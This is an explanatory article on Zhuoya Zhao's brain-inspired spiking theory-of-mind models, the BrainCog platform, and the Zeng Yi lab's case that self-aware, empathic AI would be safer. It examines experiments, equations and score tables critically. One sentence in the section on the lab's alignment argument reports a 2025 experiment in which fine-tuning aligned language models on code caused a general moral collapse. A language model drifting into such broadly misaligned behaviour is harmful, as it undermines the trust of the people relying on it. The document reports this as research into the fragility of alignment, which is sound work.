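# Zhuoya Zhao's theory-of-mind models, BrainCog and Zeng Yi's program for brain-inspired moral AI

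## BrainCog and the place of Zhao's model in it

Zhuoya Zhao is a researcher in brain-inspired artificial intelligence at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. She builds models that let one artificial agent work out what another can see, what it believes and what it will do next, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Her lab, the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab under Zeng Yi, develops an open-source software platform called BrainCog, which includes one of her models. Zeng also works on AI ethics and governance, and his lab argues that machines would be safer if they had a sense of self and an understanding of others. Zhao's experiments are relevant to that argument because her agents use their understanding of others to prevent accidents.

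On her BrainCog Lab page, Zhao describes her long-term goal as a theory-of-mind network "for safe and interpretable decision-making". In November 2025 the page still listed her as a PhD candidate, although "Dr" was printed above that, so it may be out of date. The CSAuthors index entry *Zhuoya Zhao* lists at least eight papers from 2022 to 2025, the latest on reinforcement learning.

Zhao's and Zeng's names are written family name first in Chinese (Zhao Zhuoya, Zeng Yi) and usually family name last in English-language journals (Zhuoya Zhao, Yi Zeng).

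### Spiking neurons and how they learn

Most artificial neural networks pass continuous numbers from unit to unit. In a spiking neural network (SNN) the units send brief pulses over time, as biological neurons do, and stay silent in between. The unit that BrainCog's models use most is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-Cog*, the preprint of the platform's founding paper, write it as

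τ · dV/dt = −V + I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, I is the input current from other neurons, and τ is a time constant that sets how slowly the voltage responds. Input pushes V up, and the −V term makes it leak away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage drops back. If the threshold is 1, τ is 10 milliseconds and V starts at zero, a steady input of 2 makes the neuron fire after about 7 milliseconds, and an input of 1.5 after about 11. An input of 0.9 never makes it fire, because the leak cancels the input before V reaches 1. A stronger input therefore produces an earlier spike, so the spike's timing can carry information about the input's strength.

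Timing also drives learning. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a connection strengthens or weakens according to which of its two neurons fired first. If Δt is the receiving neuron's spike time minus the sending neuron's, the change in the connection is

W(Δt) = A₊ · exp(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt > 0

W(Δt) = −A₋ · exp(Δt/τ₋) when Δt < 0

When the sender fires just before the receiver, it may have helped cause the receiver's spike, and the connection strengthens. When the receiver fires first, the connection weakens. Both changes get smaller as the gap between the spikes widens. τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly they shrink, and A₊ and A₋ set their maximum size. Networks whose units hold only an average firing rate have trouble reproducing this rule because they keep no record of individual spikes, as the introduction to *Artificial cerebellum on FPGA* explains. This is a large part of why a lab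 that wants brain-like learning would use spiking networks even though they are harder to train.

STDP picks up which events follow which, but it has no notion of success. Reward-modulated STDP (R-STDP) adds one. The timing-based change goes first into a temporary store, the eligibility trace e:

Δe = −e/τₑ + Δw(STDP)

The trace decays with time constant τₑ. If a reward r arrives before the trace fades, the connection changes in proportion to the reward and the trace. (Zeng and colleagues write this step as Δw = r · Δe, which multiplies the reward by the change in the trace; the usual form of the rule multiplies it by the trace itself.) A positive reward reinforces what the network just did, and a negative one makes it less likely. Zhao's model uses this rule to learn to predict other agents.

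### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others and to distinguish them from one's own. This distinction makes the ability hard to test, because a child who expects a friend to look for a toy where it is may understand the friend's mind or may only know where the toy is.

The false-belief test separates the two. In the classic version, a character puts an object in one place and leaves the room, and someone moves the object while she is away. A child who saw the move has to say where the character will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the old location, even though the child knows the object is no longer there. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* (2020), from an earlier project of the lab, describes a model that learned from a robot's own experience. The researchers ran it on humanoid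 robots and reported that a robot passed the test.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks*, applied the same idea to accidents. An agent with a limited view can hold a false belief, for example that the way ahead is clear, and walk into danger. A bystander who sees more, and knows that the agent sees less, can step in. Their model, ToM-SNN, is the one included in BrainCog.

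### What BrainCog contains

The BrainCog Lab dates from June 2013. Its stated long-term aim is "brain-inspired conscious living AI" for a society that humans and AI share, and BrainCog is the infrastructure for that aim. Zeng and colleagues describe nine years of work on its modules. They built it on PyTorch, the standard deep-learning library, so that AI researchers could start using it quickly.

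BrainCog's lowest level consists of interchangeable parts. The founding paper describes five neuron models, ranging from a simple integrator with no leak to the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track a cell's individual ion channels. It also describes five learning rules, including STDP and R-STDP, and four ways of turning an input such as a pixel into spikes. The lab combines these parts into models of brain regions, including the basal ganglia for choosing between actions, the hippocampus for memory, and the prefrontal cortex for working memory and planning.

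The regions in turn combine into circuits, which the lab sorts into five groups of cognitive functions and maps onto 28 areas of the mammalian brain:

- Perception and learning covers image recognition and the joining of several senses into one concept.
- Decision making includes a model that plays the game Flappy Bird and can steer drones.
- Motor control has a network that moves a humanoid robot's arms to play the piano.
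- Knowledge representation and reasoning runs from causal reasoning to composing melodies in the style of Bach.
- Social cognition is where Zhao's work sits.

BrainCog's anatomical names can mislead. Its "insula", for instance, is a small network that becomes active when a movement the robot sees matches the one it predicted. Neuroscientists link the insula to self-recognition, so the name has a basis, but the module reproduces only one proposed function of that region and very little of its biological structure.

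The platform also combines two kinds of learning, one much more biologically realistic than the other. A network that learned by STDP, without labels, recognized 97.9% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a very easy benchmark. For harder images, the lab adapted backpropagation, the error-correction method of ordinary deep learning, to spikes and got 92.3% on the small color photographs of CIFAR-10. Much of BrainCog's performance on standard AI tasks therefore comes from methods borrowed from deep learning. The modules in Zhao's pathway are of the more biologically realistic kind and are tiny by comparison.

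Besides its AI models, BrainCog includes simulations of real brains. Some reproduce one function. A simulated fruit-fly circuit, given conflicting cues of color and shape, follows the more salient cue, much as flies do in the laboratory. A model of prefrontal cortex held an image in memory more accurately when the researchers replaced its rodent neurons with human ones without changing the wiring. Other simulations reproduce brain structure on a large scale. The macaque simulation has 1.21 billion neurons in 383 areas, about a fifth as many neurons as a real macaque brain. The human one has 0.86 billion neurons in 246 areas, about a hundredth as many as a real human brain, and its connections run both ways between areas because no map of their direction existed. Zeng and colleagues show neurons firing in these large models but do not report the models using that activity to perform any function.

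Researchers have long disputed whether such models would ever produce behavior, and the dispute matters for how BrainCog compares with its rivals. One of them, Nengo, is a simulator for building brain models that perform tasks. The 2014 paper *Nengo* argued that cognition had not emerged from wiring up detailed neurons according to biological statistics, and that there were good reasons to think it might never. Nengo's designers instead started from the function and worked down to the neurons. The best-known result is SPAUN, a model of 2.5 million neurons that recognizes images, answers questions and solves simple reasoning problems. Zeng and colleagues object that SPAUN cannot handle the difficult tasks that deep learning can.

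BrainCog's developers compare it with two other platforms. SpikingJelly brings deep learning to spiking networks and performs well, but they think it takes little from the brain and does not aim to simulate one. BrainPy is strong on simulating and analyzing neural dynamics but leaves out the training of deep spiking networks. *BrainPy, a flexible, integrative, efficient, and extensible framework* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a general tool for programming brain dynamics, which fits that description. BrainCog's developers say their platform covers both kinds of work and also ships finished cognitive functions. It does have this breadth, but they describe the other platforms' limits without testing the three against each other on a common task.

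### Three robots at a mirror

BrainCog's social cognition model has two pathways, one for recognizing one's own body and one for theory of mind. The lab tests bodily self-perception with a variant of the mirror test. In the animal version, a researcher usually marks the animal somewhere it can see only in a mirror and watches whether it touches the mark on its own body. In the lab's version, three unmarked robots with identical bodies move their arms at random in front of a mirror at the same time, and each has to pick out its own reflection.

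The robots cannot tell themselves apart by appearance, so they have to use movement. During training, one group of neurons in each robot receives the angle of the robot's own arm, and another receives the angles it sees in the mirror. STDP strengthens the links between angles that occur together. In the test, each robot moves, uses those links to predict what the movement should look like, and compares the prediction with the three moving images. When an image matches the prediction, the "insula" network becomes active and the robot identifies that image as itself.

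This is a neat solution to a well-defined problem, which is harder than it sounds because the robots are identical. But the robot has learned only a correspondence between motor and visual signals, which lets it tell which moving arm it controls. The experiment gives no reason to think it has any further idea of itself, and much of the lab's later argument about self-aware machines starts from results of this kind.

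### The theory-of-mind pathway

The second pathway comes from Zhao's 2022 article. In the preprint, Zeng and colleagues say there are three modules but name four: perspective taking, policy inference, action prediction and state evaluation. They describe all of them except policy inference, so readers need Zhao's article to learn how that step works.

Perspective taking is a simple calculation on a grid. One matrix has a 1 for every cell visible from the other agent's position and a 0 for every other cell. A second matrix has a 1 for every cell that contains an object. Their intersection gives the objects the other agent can see. If three cells are in a row and the third is behind a wall, the visibility entries are 1, 1, 0. If the second and third cells contain objects, the object entries are 0, 1, 1. The intersection is 0, 1, 0, so the other agent sees the object in the second cell but not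 the one behind the wall. The observer then sets aside its own knowledge and reasons from this reduced view. Zeng and colleagues compare this to the way a region of the frontal lobe suppresses information about the self when people think about others.

They state that the calculation assumes the observer already knows the environment. The observer has the map, so it can compute what anyone would see from any point on it. Inferring another's view from partial and uncertain information would be much harder.

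The estimated view goes into the action prediction module, a single layer of spiking neurons that compete so that one predicted action wins. R-STDP trains the module with a positive reward when the prediction matches what the other agent does and a negative reward otherwise. State evaluation, also a single layer, labels the predicted state safe or unsafe.

The lab calls its demonstration the AI Safety Risks Experiment. A green agent watches two others move through two environments. In a third, slightly different one, a crossing blocks the agents' views of each other and they may collide. The green agent foresees the danger and helps only if it has theory of mind. Zeng and colleagues count the rescue as success. The platform paper presents the outcome in example pictures and doesn't report the number of trials or a success rate.

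### Authorship, citations and code

In their conclusion, Zeng and colleagues write that they have begun extending BrainCog and BORN (the general-purpose engine they are building from it) to theory of mind, consciousness and morality. They cite the robot mirror study for consciousness and Zhao's 2022 article for both theory of mind and morality.

The second of those citations uses her model to support an ambitious claim. The training they describe rewards correct prediction, and the evaluation sorts states into safe and unsafe. People would certainly approve of helping an agent out of danger, but the account doesn't describe the agent weighing one party's interest against another's, or choosing between helping and a goal of its own, which is where morality usually becomes difficult.

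Zhuoya Zhao supplied a component that the lab's leaders then built into a larger program, and nothing in the record indicates that she directs that program. She is the first of five authors on the 2022 article. On the BrainCog paper she is eleventh of 19 and is not one of the five listed as equal contributors: Yi Zeng, Dongcheng Zhao, Feifei Zhao, Guobin Shen and Yiting Dong. (Four of the 19 have the surname Zhao, and the "Zhao" in a short citation to "Zeng, Zhao and colleagues" is Dongcheng.) The computer science bibliography dblp lists her ninth of 20 on BriSe AI, the lab's 2024 proposal for AI with a layered self.

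Her MAToM-SNN and ToCM models came after the 2022 preprint. MAToM-SNN is for agents that cooperate and compete. *A Brain-inspired Theory of Collective Mind Model for Efficient Social Cooperation* (2023) introduces ToCM, which is for whole groups. The MAToM-SNN code is in a separate GitHub repository, *MAToM*, and needs BrainCog to run. In August 2026 that repository had one star, and the paper listed for citation was by another research group.

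The main repository has a wider following, with 512 stars and 76 forks recorded by the open-source index Ecosyste.ms in April 2025 and a latest update on the 27th of that month. BrainCog's README of October 2024 gives the number of algorithms as at least 18. It also adds "Safety and Security" and "Development and Evolution" to the list of function groups, though the text above the list still refers to five groups.

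The theory-of-mind code seems poorly maintained. In January 2024 a user reported on BrainCog's *Issues* page that the folder for FOToM, one of the social cognition projects, was missing some of its algorithms, and the report was still open in November 2025. As of March 2026, the core code and examples on OpenI, a Chinese code-hosting site where the lab also publishes BrainCog, had not changed for about two years. People still install the platform, though. In June 2026 the documentation of STEP, a benchmark for spiking networks, listed BrainCog as a required package.

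## What the experiments with Zhao's models found

The main addition in Zhao's 2022 model to the lab's earlier work was policy inference, a step that the BrainCog paper names but does not describe. In her experiments, a bystander has to guess what kind of pedestrian it is watching before it can predict what the pedestrian will do. The lab's previous model, Brain-ToM, lacked this step and treated every other agent as a copy of itself.

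### Brain-ToM and the blindfold

One of Brain-ToM's robot experiments is modeled on a study of 18-month-old infants. Some of the infants wore an opaque blindfold, and others wore a trick one that looked the same but let them see through it. They then watched an actor put on a similar-looking blindfold while a puppet took away a hidden object. The infants who had worn the opaque blindfold expected the actor to behave as if the object were still there, and the others did not. Both groups had used their own experience to work out what the actor could see.

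In *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*, Zeng Yi and five co-authors gave a humanoid robot similar training. The robot learned from its own experience when it can and cannot see, and that objects continue to exist when out of sight. It then applied both lessons to another robot.

The model keeps what the robot knows and what the other robot has seen in separate groups of neurons, named after parts of the temporo-parietal junction, a brain region involved in telling self from other. When the two conflict, another group, named after the inferior frontal gyrus, suppresses the robot's own information so that the other robot's is passed on. The same suppression happens again when the robot's belief about the object conflicts with the belief it has inferred for the other robot. The researchers found that success depended on the robot's self-experience and on how mature the simulated areas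 and their connections were, including the inhibitory ones. This makes sense, because a robot that could not suppress its own knowledge would answer from it, as most three-year-olds do.

The robot's task was easier than the infants' in one respect. Software matched most of what the camera saw against stored image templates and passed the results to the network as on-or-off signals, such as whether the other robot was wearing a blindfold.

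### One decision in ToM-SNN

Zhao and colleagues kept Brain-ToM's suppression circuit and added modules for predicting behavior. Suppose a pedestrian is walking beside a wall toward its goal, and a second pedestrian is approaching on the other side. A bystander can see both.

The first module, perspective taking, imitates the temporo-parietal junction and the inferior frontal gyrus. Its estimate of the first pedestrian's view leaves out the second pedestrian. The module's connections are fixed, so it does not learn.

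Policy inference imitates the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which the researchers associate with judging other people's styles of behavior. From the positions of the agents now and one step earlier, it classifies the pedestrian as reckless, experienced or cautious. Zhao and colleagues trained it by R-STDP, the reward-based rule described earlier, with the reward

r = 1 − 2 · |guessed style − true style|

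A correct guess earns a reward of 1, and the reward falls toward −1 as the guess gets worse. Calculating the reward requires knowing the pedestrian's true style, so the module learns from labeled examples. The module has only three possible answers, so it would have to assign a pedestrian with a fourth style to one of them.

The action prediction module imitates the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. It uses the estimated view and the inferred style to pick one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay. R-STDP trains this module too, with rewards of 1 and −1. A reckless pedestrian will keep walking regardless of what it sees. An experienced one avoids others it can see, but here the wall hides the danger, so it will probably keep walking too. A cautious one will move away from the wall.

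Finally, state evaluation imitates the anterior cingulate cortex. It combines the predicted action with information about the environment and labels the pedestrian's next state safe or unsafe. STDP without a reward was enough to train it because there are only two categories.

In the three trained modules, six neurons represent each possible answer, and the module chooses the answer whose neurons fire the most spikes. A researcher can therefore see which style and action the model predicted before it labeled a state unsafe. Zhao and colleagues present this as an advantage over networks trained end to end, whose intermediate steps are hard to interpret. The advantage is real, but it depends on the researchers having decided in advance what the steps should be.

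The bystander then follows a rule that the researchers wrote by hand. If the predicted state is unsafe, the bystander stops the pedestrian from moving on, and if it is safe, the bystander continues toward its own goal. The helping response is therefore built in, and the model learns only when to use it.

### The grid experiment

The tests took place on a 7×7 grid with a bystander, two pedestrians and randomly placed walls that blocked movement and sight. Each agent had its own goal to reach.

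Zhao and colleagues trained the three styles of agent with different rewards. The reckless agent's reward was the fraction by which it shortened its distance to the goal, so moving from four cells away to three earned 0.25. The experienced agent had the same reward plus a penalty of 5 for a collision. The cautious agent also had that penalty, and when it was within a cell of a wall, its reward depended on moving away. The bystander used the reckless policy for its own movements, so its helpfulness did not come from the reward that shaped the rest of its behavior.

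Training lasted 300 episodes, in random environments with either two agents, or one agent and walls. The tests combined three agents with walls, in layouts that differed from those used in training. The first pedestrian was always reckless. The researchers ran 100 random tests for each style of the second pedestrian, without telling the bystander which style it was facing.

Each agent's performance score was

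P = max(50 − 3t − 40 if it collided − 10 if it helped, 0)

where t is the number of time steps it took to reach its goal. An agent that arrives in four steps scores 38. If it also helped someone it scores 28, and if it collided it scores 0.

### What the scores measure

Of the test results, Zhao and colleagues give only the bystander's average scores as numbers. They ran the same test with the bystander using Brain-ToM.

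| Second pedestrian | Bystander with ToM-SNN | Bystander with Brain-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 35.93 ± 3.83 | 36.00 ± 3.74 |
| Experienced | 37.28 ± 2.42 | 36.18 ± 3.77 |
| Cautious | 37.76 ± 0.82 | 36.26 ± 3.58 |

These scores measure how much the bystander lost by helping. They don't count rescues, so a bystander that never helped anyone would score better than every entry in the table as long as it avoided collisions itself.

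The scores allow a rough estimate of how often the bystander intervened. Beside a cautious pedestrian, the ToM-SNN bystander averaged almost exactly the 38 points of an unassisted four-step trip, so it can hardly ever have intervened. It loses 10 points each time it does. If its own trips took about equally long in every condition, it intervened in about 18 of the 100 runs with a reckless pedestrian and about 5 with an experienced one. The spread of the scores fits this estimate, since a 10-point penalty in 18% of runs gives a standard deviation of 3.8. The same arithmetic for Brain-ToM gives roughly 18, 16 and 15 interventions.

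Policy inference changed the bystander's behavior. Brain-ToM stepped in about equally often for every pedestrian, as expected of a model that treats others as similar to itself, while ToM-SNN stepped in much less for pedestrians that were better at looking after themselves.

It is harder to tell whether ToM-SNN also chose the right moments. The effect on safety appears only in histograms of the second pedestrian's collisions and scores. According to Zhao and colleagues, these show clearly fewer collisions for reckless and experienced pedestrians when the bystander had the model, and almost no change for cautious ones. Cautious pedestrians still had occasional accidents, which the researchers attribute to erratic behavior in some random environments and say can be ignored in evaluating the model. But a bystander might have prevented those accidents, and ToM-SNN's cost is low beside cautious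 pedestrians because it stays out of the way.

The histograms compare a bystander that has the model with one that doesn't. The second has nothing to trigger a rescue, so any reasonably accurate danger detector would also reduce collisions relative to it. The researchers did not test a bystander that predicted movements without taking the pedestrian's perspective, so the results don't show that representing the pedestrian's false belief mattered.

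Zhao and colleagues write that the model helps others as much as possible while minimizing its own losses. This suggests a trade-off, but the bystander never weighs its losses against the help it gives. It loses fewer points with careful pedestrians because it predicts danger less often, and it would still help if doing so lost it 30 points instead of 10.

They acknowledged that the experiment covered only one kind of risk, and only one risk at a time. They hoped later versions would draw on the mirror neuron system (brain cells that respond both to performing an action and to seeing it) and handle decisions under moral uncertainty. A month after publication, *Corrigendum* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) added a missing citation for a passage on how the network encodes its inputs.

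The lab also described the work in a post titled *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022). Cognitive empathy means understanding what another thinks or believes, and ToM-SNN does a simple version of this when it estimates a pedestrian's view. The model does not represent feelings, so it does not have affective empathy, which is sharing what another feels.

### MAToM-SNN: predicting teammates and rivals

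In the 2022 experiment, only the bystander had a theory of mind. Zhao's 2023 model, MAToM-SNN, is for settings where several agents learn at once and each has to anticipate the others. The usual approach is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by trial and error from rewards. Agents trained this way mostly choose their actions from what they currently observe, so a move that worked well earlier can work badly later as the other agents learn.

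In MAToM-SNN, each agent uses two modules to predict what the others will do. Self-MAToM bases its predictions on the agent's own experience, and Other-MAToM bases them on observations of the other agents. A separate decision-making module then adjusts the agent's behavior to the predicted actions.

The two modules have complementary weaknesses. An agent that relies on its own experience can predict a stranger's behavior immediately, but its predictions will be wrong if the stranger behaves differently from the agent. Brain-ToM had this problem with cautious pedestrians. Observation can pick up those differences, but only after the agent has watched the stranger for a while.

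In both cooperative and competitive tasks, agents with the model earned higher rewards than agents trained by traditional multi-agent methods. This is evidence that predicting others is useful, but weaker evidence of theory of mind in the psychologists' sense, because an agent can predict a rival's next move from its habits without attributing any belief to it. The emphasis had also moved from protecting others to performing well, and in a competitive task an agent can use a better model of its opponent to beat it.

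### ToCM: one model for a whole group

Modeling each agent separately takes much more computation as the group grows. If every agent keeps a model of every other, four agents need 12 models and ten need 90. *A Brain-inspired Theory of Collective Mind Model for Efficient Social Cooperation*, to which Zhuoya Zhao and Feifei Zhao contributed equally, replaces these models with a single network that all the agents share. The idea comes from psychology, where a theory of collective mind is a person's representation of a group they belong to as having a shared perspective.

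The training objective comes from the free-energy principle, a theory according to which brains act to minimize surprise, or prediction error, over time. Let o be an observation, s the hidden state behind it, and q(s) the model's current guess about that state. The free energy is

F = −ln p(o) + D_KL(q(s) ‖ p(s|o))

The first term is the surprise, which is large when the observation is improbable. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from the correct conclusion given the observation. It is never negative, and it is zero when the guess is correct.

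The trouble is that p(o) is usually impossible to compute, so the researchers use an equivalent form:

F = −E_q[ln p(o|s)] + D_KL(q(s) ‖ p(s))

Here the first term penalizes a guess that explains the observation badly, and the second penalizes a guess that strays from the model's prior expectation. Suppose a teammate is equally likely to be heading for a goal on the left or one on the right, and it steps left. Agents take that step 80% of the time when going to the left goal and 20% of the time when going to the right. If the model's guess stays at 50–50, the free energy is 0.92. If the guess changes to 80–20, the first term is 0.50 and the second 0.19, for a total of 0.69. This is the minimum, and it equals the surprise of the step left, which had an overall probability of one half. Minimizing free energy therefore gives the correct inference about where the teammate is going.

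ToCM applies this over time with three components:

- The encoder compresses the agents' observations into a "mental state", a list of numbers, and then into a hidden state. One part of the hidden state carries memory forward and the other is random, which represents uncertainty.
- The predictor estimates the next hidden state from the current one and the agents' actions. It uses an attention mechanism, which weighs the relevance of different inputs, and a gated recurrent unit, a standard deep-learning component for remembering sequences.
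- The decoder turns the predicted hidden state back into observations, actions and rewards, which the researchers compare with what really happened.

The training loss is the sum of the errors in the three decoded quantities and a divergence term. The divergence term trains the predictor to forecast, from the past alone, the state that the encoder infers after seeing the new observation.

Once ToCM can predict the next observation and reward, it can stand in for the environment. The agents first act in the real task, and ToCM trains on their stored experience. The agents then practice inside its predictions, which the researchers call an imaginative space, before they return to the real task. This practice uses no real interactions, so the agents should need fewer of them. They also receive the predicted next observation as an extra input when they choose an action.

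ToCM keeps very little of ToM-SNN's design. It has no modules named after brain areas and does not use R-STDP. The networks that choose actions can still use spiking neurons, but the researchers trained them with surrogate gradients, a technique that lets ordinary deep-learning methods work on spikes. ToCM is essentially a learned world model of the kind used in mainstream reinforcement learning, with a psychological and neuroscientific interpretation attached. This makes it much more powerful than ToM-SNN but somewhat harder to interpret, because its "mental state" is a vector whose entries have no assigned meaning. Researchers can inspect only what the decoder produces from that vector.

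### Results in navigation and StarCraft

The simpler tests were navigation tasks. In cooperative navigation, two to four agents have 25 steps to cover an equal number of goals, so each does better if it avoids the goals its teammates are heading for. In heterogeneous navigation, half the agents are large and slow, and the other half are small and fast. The researchers compared ToCM with the earlier model, MAToM, after 300,000 training steps. Higher rewards are better, so negative rewards are better when they are closer to zero.

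| Task | Agents | MAToM | ToCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 2 | −118.39 ± 0.09 | −85.61 ± 2.26 |
| Cooperative navigation | 3 | −203.10 ± 0.30 | −137.64 ± 2.51 |
| Cooperative navigation | 4 | −299.30 ± 0.21 | −219.51 ± 6.55 |
| Heterogeneous navigation | 2 | 4.84 ± 0.04 | 57.22 ± 3.18 |
| Heterogeneous navigation | 4 | 36.81 ± 0.29 | 108.98 ± 6.77 |

ToCM won all five by margins much larger than the variation between runs. Its results varied more than MAToM's, which the researchers attribute to its poor performance early in training, before it had seen enough data. The comparison stops at 300,000 steps, so it measures how fast the agents learned, and world models tend to be strongest when real experience is scarce. MAToM might have caught up with more training.

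The harder tests were four small battles in the video game StarCraft II, with at most five units on each side. Building a good imaginative space while learning to fight proved inefficient, so the researchers first trained ToCM for 200,000 steps. They report that it significantly outperformed four standard methods (VDN, QMIX, MADDPG and MAPPO), but they show the win rates only as learning curves. They also write that tasks this complex need conventional deep networks, even though the program is built on spiking networks, and they tested a non-spiking version alongside the spiking one.

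Training ToCM on one battle, with two kinds of units on each side, also helped agents learn two other battles faster than they did from scratch. All three battles share at least one type of unit, so this is transfer between closely related tasks.

None of the four standard methods learns a model of its environment. The researchers cite a multi-agent method that does, but they didn't test against it. The gains could therefore come mostly from having any world model, rather than from the collective mind. The experiments also don't separate the benefit of imagined practice from that of the extra input. The researchers left out all theory-of-mind models except MAToM because, they said, most had been tested only in small, purpose-built grid worlds.

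The experiments with ToCM give weaker evidence of theory of mind itself than the 2022 experiments did. Nobody can observe a mental state directly, so the researchers judged ToCM by how well it predicted observations, and it did this well. But in the navigation tasks, every agent can see everything relevant, so none can hold the kind of false belief that led ToM-SNN's pedestrians into danger. The StarCraft battles do hide information, but the researchers measured how often the agents won and did not test whether ToCM represented what a particular agent wrongly believed.

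### Work by other groups

Other researchers have noticed these models. In *On computational models of theory of mind and the imitative reinforcement learning*, Gorgan Mohammadi and Ganjtabesh (2024) of the University of Tehran reviewed computational approaches and proposed their own spiking network. Their agent watches an expert, infers its goals and imitates it, using mechanisms based on the mirror neuron system. Zhao and colleagues had named that system as a direction for future work, and the Tehran group pursued it independently. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites both Brain-ToM and the MAToM-SNN article.

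Such citations show interest in the models, but no outside group appears to have published a replication of Zhao's results. The GitHub page for MAToM-SNN has installation instructions and a single command to run the code, so others could try to replicate that work. Zhao and colleagues also promised to make the raw data from the 2022 experiment available, which would let others count the collisions behind the histograms.

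## The argument that a self-aware, moral AI would be safe

The lab is building a general-purpose engine called BORN from BrainCog. According to the BrainCog site, the near-term goal is a learning system that coordinates many cognitive functions by itself to solve complex problems. The ultimate goal is "living Artificial General Intelligence" that would be "a moral member of the future symbiotic society", which people would share with machines.

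The lab also wants its AI to be conscious. It argues that consciousness would make a superintelligence safer, though to many people a conscious one sounds more dangerous. In its view, current AI processes information without a self, and a machine without a self cannot really understand others. A machine that did understand others could feel empathy for them, and empathy would lead it to treat them well even in situations that no rule covers.

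### Why the lab wants AI to have a self

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) set out the first step of the argument in *Brain-inspired and Self-based Artificial Intelligence*, the BriSe AI proposal, which Zhuoya Zhao co-wrote. They reject Turing's idea that a machine is intelligent if it behaves like an intelligent person, and cite John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language. They conclude from Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" that a machine cannot truly think without a sense of self.

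Descartes's argument can't show that a language model isn't thinking. It lets a thinker be certain of its own existence, but it gives an outsider no way to tell whether something else is thinking. It also doesn't imply that a self has to exist before thinking can start. A system might acquire a self by learning to think.

In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to morality, drawing on the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529). They write that an AI has neither good nor evil in it before training, and that training on human data introduces both. Developers then use human feedback to teach it which is which. But they argue that knowing good from evil requires understanding, which requires thinking, which in turn requires a self. They therefore call the current method "very misleading" and say it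 cannot produce a moral AI.

Other Chinese scholars share their doubts about the method. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026), ethicists at Southeast University, point to a 2025 experiment in which fine-tuning apparently well-aligned language models on code caused a general moral collapse. They conclude that alignment is far more fragile than assumed. That is a good reason to look for a better method, but it isn't evidence that AI needs a self to be safe.

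### Five levels of self

BriSe AI divides the self into five levels, each supporting the next. The higher levels are also supposed to supervise the lower ones and turn information processing into understanding.

| Level | What the agent should have | What the lab reports having built |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Perception and Learning | Recognition of its surroundings | A robot that identified 40 objects by sight, sound and touch with 94% accuracy |
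| 1. Bodily Self | A model of its own body and movements | Robots that pass a mirror test and show the rubber hand illusion |
| 2. Autonomous Self | Its own experience, and awareness of what its actions cause | Models of Pavlovian conditioning, game playing and drone flight |
| 3. Social Self | A distinction between self and others, empathy, morality | Brain-ToM, Zhao's models and a model of affective empathy |
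| 4. Conceptual Self | A life story, an identity, values and goals | None |

The top level, where an agent would have values of its own, exists only as a description. The supervision from above is also untested. The paper, which Zeng and colleagues revised in June 2025, contains no experiment comparing the same learner with and without a self.

The lower levels do contain working models, and a robot version of the rubber hand illusion shows what kind of self they have. In the human version, people who watch someone stroke a rubber hand while their own hidden hand is stroked in the same way often start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. For the robot, the researchers shifted the hand it saw away from its real one. When the shift was small, the robot relied mainly on vision. As the shift grew, it relied more on its joint sensors, and at large angles it no longer treated the hand as its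 own. Monkeys behave similarly.

This is a good model of how a brain might weigh two sources of information about the body. It is a self-model in the functional sense that the system represents its own body and uses that representation. Like the mirror test, it doesn't show that the system is aware, yet Zeng and colleagues write that Level 2 culminates in an agent "possessing self-consciousness".

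They also hold language models and robots to different standards. They cite the Chinese Room to deny that a language model's behavior shows understanding, but the same objection should apply to a robot that passes the mirror test or the false-belief test, because those are also tests of behavior.

### Zhao's step: understanding others

In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, an undated set of slides, Zeng lays out the path to morality as a sequence: self-perception, distinguishing oneself from others, the two kinds of empathy, altruism, moral intuition, moral reasoning and finally moral decision-making. He labels the whole progression "From Value Alignment to Moral AI", and describes value alignment as passive and moral AI as active.

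Zhao's models supply the cognitive empathy in this sequence. The BriSe AI paper places them at the Social Self level, where ToM-SNN is its example of helping others avoid danger and MAToM-SNN its example of better cooperation. MAToM-SNN most clearly depends on the lower levels, because it uses the agent's own experience.

Predicting others doesn't make an agent care about them. MAToM-SNN's agents also used their predictions against rivals, and ToM-SNN helped only because of its hand-written rule. Feifei Zhao and other members of the lab make much the same point in a later paper. They describe work like MAToM-SNN as "not directly related to altruistic decision making", and note that models like ToM-SNN never had to choose between their own interests and someone else's.

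### Affective empathy as a motive

That later paper is the lab's main attempt to supply the missing motive. Feifei Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, built a small spiking network of about 16,000 parameters that is meant to share another agent's distress. ("Emotional empathy" is their term for affective empathy.)

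The network first learns from the agent's own experience. When the agent runs into danger, its emotion neurons fire and its color changes from green to red. STDP links the emotion to the sight of the color through "mirror" neurons. Later, when the agent sees another agent turn red, the same links activate its own emotion neurons.

These neurons inhibit a group of simulated dopamine neurons, and this is how distress becomes a motive. Let S be the firing rate of the dopamine neurons and P the rate the model expects. The empathic reward is

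DA = 30 · (S − P)

and after each step P moves a fifth of the way toward S. Suppose another agent's distress has held S at 0.2 for long enough that P is also 0.2. If helping raises S to 0.7, the reward is 30 × 0.5 = 15. One step later P has risen to 0.3, and the reward falls to 12. The agent gets its reward for the relief, which soon wears off.

The researchers add this to the reward for the agent's own task:

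R_moral = R_self-task + DA

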